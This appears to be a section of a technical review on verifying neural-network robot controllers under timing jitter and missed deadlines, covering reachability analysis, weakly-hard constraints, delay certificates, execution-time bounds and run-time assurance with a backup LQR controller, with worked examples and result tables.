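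Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, take a policy trained on recorded data and fine-tune it with harmful alterations to its commands. They argue that recorded data alone cannot teach the necessary corrections, because the recordings contain no altered commands. Logs from a robot with regular timing likewise contain no late commands. To save computing time, the team calculates the alterations once, against the original policy. Those alterations may no longer be the most harmful ones as the policy adapts, so a final test needs a new search against the finished policy. Any policy trained alongside an adversary also needs a new search, since it may have learned to counter only that adversary's usual attacks.

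A simple alternative to minimax training is to buffer every command until J after its reading, so that the adversary has no timing left to choose. For the small robot with J = 6 ms, this makes the delay a constant 6 ms. Training a policy against the worst timing would be worth the effort only where its worst-case return exceeds that of a policy trained for the constant delay.

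## Verification of neural-network controllers under uncertain timing

Verification aims to prove that no combination of starting state and timing sequence within stated limits leads to a failure, which a search for harmful timing cannot prove. Verifying a neural-network policy usually means following whole sets of states through the control loop.

### One period of reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes sets that contain every state a system could be in. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes the usual procedure for neural controllers. It starts with a set of possible states and encloses all the commands the network can issue for them. It then encloses every state the plant can reach while the actuator holds those commands for one control period. The set at the end of that period is the starting set for the next. If none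 of the sets contains an unsafe state, during a period or at its end, the controller is safe for the time analysed. If a set does contain an unsafe state, the controller may still be safe, because the sets, like the boxes used earlier for missed deadlines, may include states that the system never reaches.

Take the small robot from earlier sections, whose command u sets its speed, and give it a network with two neurons:

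u = −40 ReLU(x) + 20 ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The period is 20 ms, and the robot starts somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method keeps a separate range for each quantity. One neuron's output lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other's between 0 and 0.1, so u lies between −24 and −14. The next position, x + 0.02u, is then between 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 and 0.6 − 0.28 = 0.32. The range has doubled in width, although the robot's true next positions lie only between 0.08 and 0.16. To get the lower bound, the method combined the lowest position with the strongest command, which the network issues only at the highest position. After another period the calculated range is −0.336 to 0.32, which still includes positions past the target, although this robot never overshoots.

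A better method keeps the relation between position and command. For positions x between 0.4 and 0.6, this network's command is within 0.5 of −30x − 4.5. The next position is then 0.4x − 0.09, give or take 0.01, so it lies between 0.06 and 0.16. Polynomial zonotopes, a way of describing sets, can preserve more complicated relations.

### When the update time is an interval

Now let each interval be anything from 17 to 23 ms. The next position is x + hu, with h as another unknown.

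| Method | Next position, h = 20 ms | Next position, h from 17 to 23 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 0.080 to 0.160 | 0.032 to 0.226 |
| Linear relation plus error | 0.060 to 0.160 | 0.009 to 0.226 |
| Separate ranges | −0.080 to 0.320 | −0.152 to 0.362 |

Much of the widening reflects real differences in the robot's position. A robot that starts at 0.6 is at 0.226 after 17 ms and at 0.094 after 23 ms, and no method can remove that difference. The rest of the widening comes from using separate ranges. With a wall at −0.1, this method can prove the first period safe if the interval is fixed but not if it varies, even though the robot never passes the target in either case.

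In this example the position changes in proportion to h, so an analyst needs to check only the two extreme intervals. For other plants, the analyst may need to split the range, for example into 17 to 19, 19 to 21 and 21 to 23 ms, and follow each part separately. Three parts per period give 59,049 combinations after ten periods, so the analyst has to merge sets of states as the analysis proceeds. After merging, the analyst can no longer tell which interval led to which state. That information is not needed if any interval can follow any other, but if the timing can change only slowly, the analysis will include sequences that cannot occur.

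Execution jitter further complicates the analysis because the old command still acts at the start of the period. If a command can be up to 6 ms late and the motor was off before, the robot's next position lies between 0.08 and 0.292. The old command usually depends on earlier positions and has no single known value, so the analysis has to track it together with the plant's state, which adds a dimension for every command variable.

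### What existing methods assume about timing

The 2022 paper on polynomial zonotopes assumes that commands change at evenly spaced times. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) allows disturbances to the plant and likewise holds each command constant between sampling instants. Some case studies include delay, such as the human delay in the aircraft collision-avoidance example from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019).

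ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, examined how the control frequency affects what a verifier can prove. Their example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a camera on its wing. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, so the analysis needs only those two variables. They divided the possible values of these variables into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell in one step. They then worked backward from the states outside the runway to find every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway, and the remaining cells are verified.

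| Control frequency | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |

More frequent updates normally improve control, so the zero at 100 Hz reflects a failure of the proof rather than bad steering. Every step adds some excess to the calculated set, and control at 100 Hz takes a hundred times as many steps as at 1 Hz for the same journey. The continuous method avoids this buildup by replacing the network in each region with a linear formula plus an error range. The plant and controller then form a single differential equation, which existing tools can analyse.

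The result for continuous control depends on the error ranges being large enough. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues chose the ranges from samples and then tried to confirm them with two network verifiers. The verifiers reached no answer for about 80 per cent of the cells, in many cases even with a 12-hour limit. Most of the decided cells passed, but in a few the network's output exceeded the range by about 5 per cent. After the team widened all the ranges by 10 per cent, the verified share was 83 per cent, but the verifiers still left most cells undecided. The figure for continuous control is therefore not yet fully proven.

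None of these results covers jitter. Proofs at 1, 2 and 10 Hz do not extend to a mixture of intervals, as the linear examples show, and continuous control has no intervals. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real control frequencies fluctuate and leave this case to future work. An analyst could extend their cell method by linking each cell to every cell the aircraft can reach from it under any permitted interval. A proof on this larger graph would hold for the intervals in any order, though it would probably verify fewer cells.

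### Missed deadlines on nonlinear plants

*SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) analyses nonlinear plants under a weakly-hard constraint, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K computations. In its model, the actuator applies zero after a miss, so the tool does not cover late commands or actuators that hold the old command.

SAW divides the safe region into cells. For each cell, it computes which cells the plant can reach in one period after a met deadline and which it can reach after a miss. It keeps the cells from which the plant stays inside the safe region for K periods, whichever m deadlines the controller misses. It then removes every cell from which the plant could be in an excluded cell K periods later, and repeats this step until no more cells are removed. If the plant starts in any remaining cell, it stays in the safe region forever.

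SAW's analysis gives each block of K periods a new allowance of m misses. If the constraint allows at most two misses in any five consecutive periods, the analysis therefore includes four in a row, two at the end of one block and two at the start of the next. Because the constraint forbids this sequence, SAW may reject a safe controller, but its proofs of safety remain valid.

SAW verified the intended starting region in all six test problems, taking 5 to 751 seconds. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, which reduced the plant to one dimension, verified none of them. SAW's result depends on cell size. It solved one problem with 100 divisions per variable but failed on the same problem with 15.

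All six controllers are linear or cubic formulas, not neural networks. The graph search would work the same way for a network, because only the one-step calculation uses the controller. The number of cells is a greater obstacle. With 50 divisions per variable, two state variables give 2,500 cells, four give 6.25 million, and the twelve needed for a drone moving in three dimensions give about 2 × 10²⁰. If the actuator holds old commands, each command variable adds another dimension to the grid.

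In *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems*, Hertneck et al. (2020) use a Lyapunov function that may rise temporarily instead of a grid. They prove that the loop eventually settles for controllers first designed in continuous time.

### A benchmark for uncertain input and output timing

*Worst-Case Analysis of Digital Control Loops with Uncertain Input/Output Timing* (2019) proposes a common test problem for verification tools. Each tool is given bounds on when a controller reads its sensors and updates its actuators, and has to prove a worst-case guarantee for the loop.

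*Stability Analysis of Multivariable Digital Control Systems with Uncertain Timing* (Gaukler, Roppenecker and Ulbrich, 2019) uses the benchmark's model for linear plants and linear controllers. Each sensor and actuator has its own timing error of less than half a period. With four sensors and three actuators, the seven events in a period can occur in 5,040 different orders, and larger systems have too many orders to treat one by one.

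The matrix for one period can be written as its value under perfect timing plus a correction for each actuator, each sensor and each actuator-sensor pair. The example needs 19 corrections instead of 5,040 cases. The size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply the square root of a Lyapunov function. If the perfect-timing matrix has size at most 0.9, the loop is stable as long as the largest possible sizes of the corrections add up to less than 0.1.

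Adding the corrections assumes that they all reach their worst case at once and in the same direction. Gaukler and colleagues accept this conservative assumption so that the method can handle many sensors and actuators, and they expect it to work only for small timing errors. The method does not cover neural networks, because their effect over a period is not a single matrix.

### Delay certificates for neural controllers

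Montazeri and Siami (2025) prove in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* that certain control loops with a neural network are stable under a constant delay of any length. Their plants are linear and positive, meaning that states that start at or above zero never become negative, as with concentrations and fluid levels.

Their method first finds two slopes, γ₁ and γ₂, such that the network's output always lies between γ₁y and γ₂y for inputs y in a chosen range. For a plant with delay τ,

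dx/dt = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + Bu(t − τ), u = network(Cx),

the matrices B and C must have no negative entries, and A₀ none off its diagonal. The certificate then needs two conditions. No entry of A₁ + Bγ₁C may be negative, which keeps the states from going below zero. The matrix A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C must describe a stable system without delay.

The example in the paper has three states. If all three are equal, each of them follows

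dx/dt = −5x(t) + 9x(t − τ) + u(t − τ).

Without control, the delayed term outweighs the decay and x grows. The network's output, which acts with the same delay, lies between −9x and −7.32x, so the delayed terms add up to between 0 and 1.68x(t − τ). This sum is never negative, so x cannot overshoot zero, and it is too small to outweigh the decay of 5x. The length of the delay affects only how quickly x shrinks.

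Few robots meet these conditions, because their positions and speeds usually take both signs. If the plant has no delayed term of its own, A₁ is zero and the network's output may not oppose the state. The plant must then be stable without control, which excludes an upright pendulum. No certificate could cover an upright pendulum for every delay, because with a long enough delay the pendulum falls before the first correction arrives.

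The theorem also does not cover jitter, because it assumes a constant delay and a network that acts continuously, without holding its commands. The equation above would remain stable under a bounded varying delay, because whenever x equals its highest recent value, it falls at a rate of at least 3.32x. Montazeri and Siami do not prove this for their general case.

They also do not measure how many stable loops their test rejects, but they do compare it with a standard method on one plant at two settings. The standard method certified one setting in 2.22 seconds and could not certify the other. Their test certified both, taking about 0.05 milliseconds for each. Their test was therefore less conservative in this one case, on a plant with the structure it requires.

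### Bounding the network's own execution time

A guarantee against bounded jitter holds only if the actual jitter stays within the bound J. Static timing analysis can bound the part of J that comes from the network's computation. An analysis tool examines the compiled program, determines how many times each loop can run, and uses a model of the processor to find the slowest path.

A plain feedforward network suits this method well because it performs the same multiplications for every input. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the usual interpreters, operating systems and general-purpose network code make the analysis difficult because they prevent a tool from listing the possible paths. The paper's program, Keras2C, turns a trained network into simple C code with fixed loops, which runs without an operating system. Pearce, Yang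 and colleagues analysed the code for Patmos, a processor whose caches and other parts make execution times predictable.

The main example is a small racing car that needs a command every 100 ms, during which it travels up to 24 cm. Its network has 24,320 connections. On a 50 MHz Patmos processor, the proven bound on the network's execution time was 82.83 ms with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of binary places. This is about 170 processor cycles per connection. With floating-point arithmetic, the bound was 3,235 ms, or about 6,650 cycles per connection, because the time for each operation is hard to predict. LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, had a bound of 752 ms even with fixed-point arithmetic.

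Pearce and colleagues also measured a million runs on a Raspberry Pi. For the racing car's network, the widely used TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster than Keras2C on average (0.096 ms against 0.98 ms) but had a longer maximum (2.269 ms against 1.401 ms). These maxima are only the longest times observed, so the true worst case could be longer.

To get J from an execution-time bound, the engineer has to add the delay caused by interruptions from other programs and any variable delay in the sensors and motors. If the car applies each command as soon as it is ready and the engineer knows no minimum execution time, the network contributes the full 82.83 ms to J. Using logical execution time to release every command 100 ms after the reading would reduce this contribution to nearly zero.

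### A backup controller that takes over

In run-time assurance, a simple program checks each of the network's commands before it takes effect and replaces it with a command from a trusted backup controller if the predicted outcome is unsafe. This method does not try to verify the network itself. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) apply it to policies that also choose how long to hold each command. These are the policies that their timing adversary crashed, as described in the previous section.

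At each decision, the policy proposes a command u and a holding time τ of one to eight ticks. The checking program predicts an angle q, such as the tilt of a pendulum, at the end of the hold:

q_predicted = q + τ × (speed of q) + ½τ² × (acceleration of q under u).

If the result exceeds a threshold (0.15 radians, or 8.6 degrees, for the pendulum), the backup LQR controller takes over for one tick. The policy then makes a new proposal. Training penalizes the policy for each takeover and rewards it for keeping the plant near its target and for holding commands longer.

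The table gives the average time between updates. The conventional method uses the same LQR and always chooses the longest hold for which a linear model predicts that a Lyapunov function will fall fast enough.

| Controller | Pendulum | CartPole | Drone in a vertical plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional choice of holding time | 202 ms | 212 ms | 80 ms |
| Learned policy with backup | 385 ms | 308 ms | 281 ms |
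| Learned policy trained and run without backup | 266 ms | 167 ms | 222 ms |

The choice of when to update mattered. An LQR that updated at fixed intervals of about 300 to 400 ms, close to the learned policies' averages, lost control of all three plants within a few seconds. But the longer holds made control less precise. Over 50 seconds, the learned policy's overall angle error on the pendulum was 23 times that of the conventional method.

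The backup also helped when the plant differed from its model. When the mass was 30 per cent lower, the conventional method failed on the pendulum and CartPole, but the learned pendulum policy completed every episode, with the backup in control for about 30 per cent of the decisions. The tests also included extra forces, but no delayed commands.

### If the backup command is late

The certificate uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, as the proofs for linear loops do. If the LQR's command takes effect at once and acts for exactly τ, the linear model multiplies the state by a matrix M(τ), the counterpart of Λ(h) in Zhang's loop. V cannot rise from any starting state if P − M(τ)ᵀPM(τ) has no negative eigenvalue. Haroon and colleagues confirmed this condition numerically for the pendulum, CartPole and the planar drone at their shortest holding times of 40 or 50 ms. The proof assumes that the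 command stays within the motor's limits, and it does not guarantee that the angle stays below the threshold, because V can fall while one component of the state grows. The tests, which showed no threshold violations, therefore provide evidence beyond the certificate.

A late update can affect the backup in two ways, one of which is to make the LQR's command act for longer than τ. This happens when the backup starts on time but the next command is late. Applying the same condition to longer holds in the published pendulum model shows that V still falls at 100, 150, 200 and 240 ms. The condition fails just before 250 ms, where the loop becomes unstable. On the pendulum, the certificate therefore has a large margin for a hold that lasts too long.

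The checking program has no general margin for a backup command that starts late, because the previous command acts in the meantime. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at a tilt of 0.1 radians and the policy proposes zero torque for 400 ms. The program predicts a tilt of 0.22 radians and calls the LQR backup. If the backup's torque of −1.09 newton metres acts at once for 50 ms, V falls from 0.170 to 0.107. But if the motor is still applying its maximum torque of 2 newton metres in the direction of the fall, V rises to 0.181 when the backup is 10 ms late and to 0.64 when it is 50 ms late.

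After a late start, the next state depends on the old command as well as on x. The condition on M(τ) leaves that command out, so the certificate does not hold, even in the linear model. Close to the upright position, where V is almost zero, even a very short delay can make V rise.

A designer could fix the backup controller's delay at its upper bound, predict the state at which its command will take effect, and prove a new certificate that includes the old command. The checking program would also have to predict the angle at every moment up to τ + J, because a late update also means the policy's command is held for longer. Running the check and the LQR on a small processor next to the motor would make J easier to bound, since neither needs a large network.

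The team's fourth plant, a drone in three dimensions with twelve state variables, has no such certificate even with perfect timing. Its LQR is unstable in the linear model if it holds commands for longer than about 37 ms, and the shortest hold in the experiment was 40 ms. The learned policy still kept the drone stable with an average interval of 302 ms and never triggered the backup, including in tests with changed mass and extra thrust. Haroon and colleagues suggest a shorter minimum hold or a redesigned LQR to restore the certificate. With a 30 ms minimum, for example, an LQR update could arrive at most about 7 ms late before the linear loop reached its stability limit.
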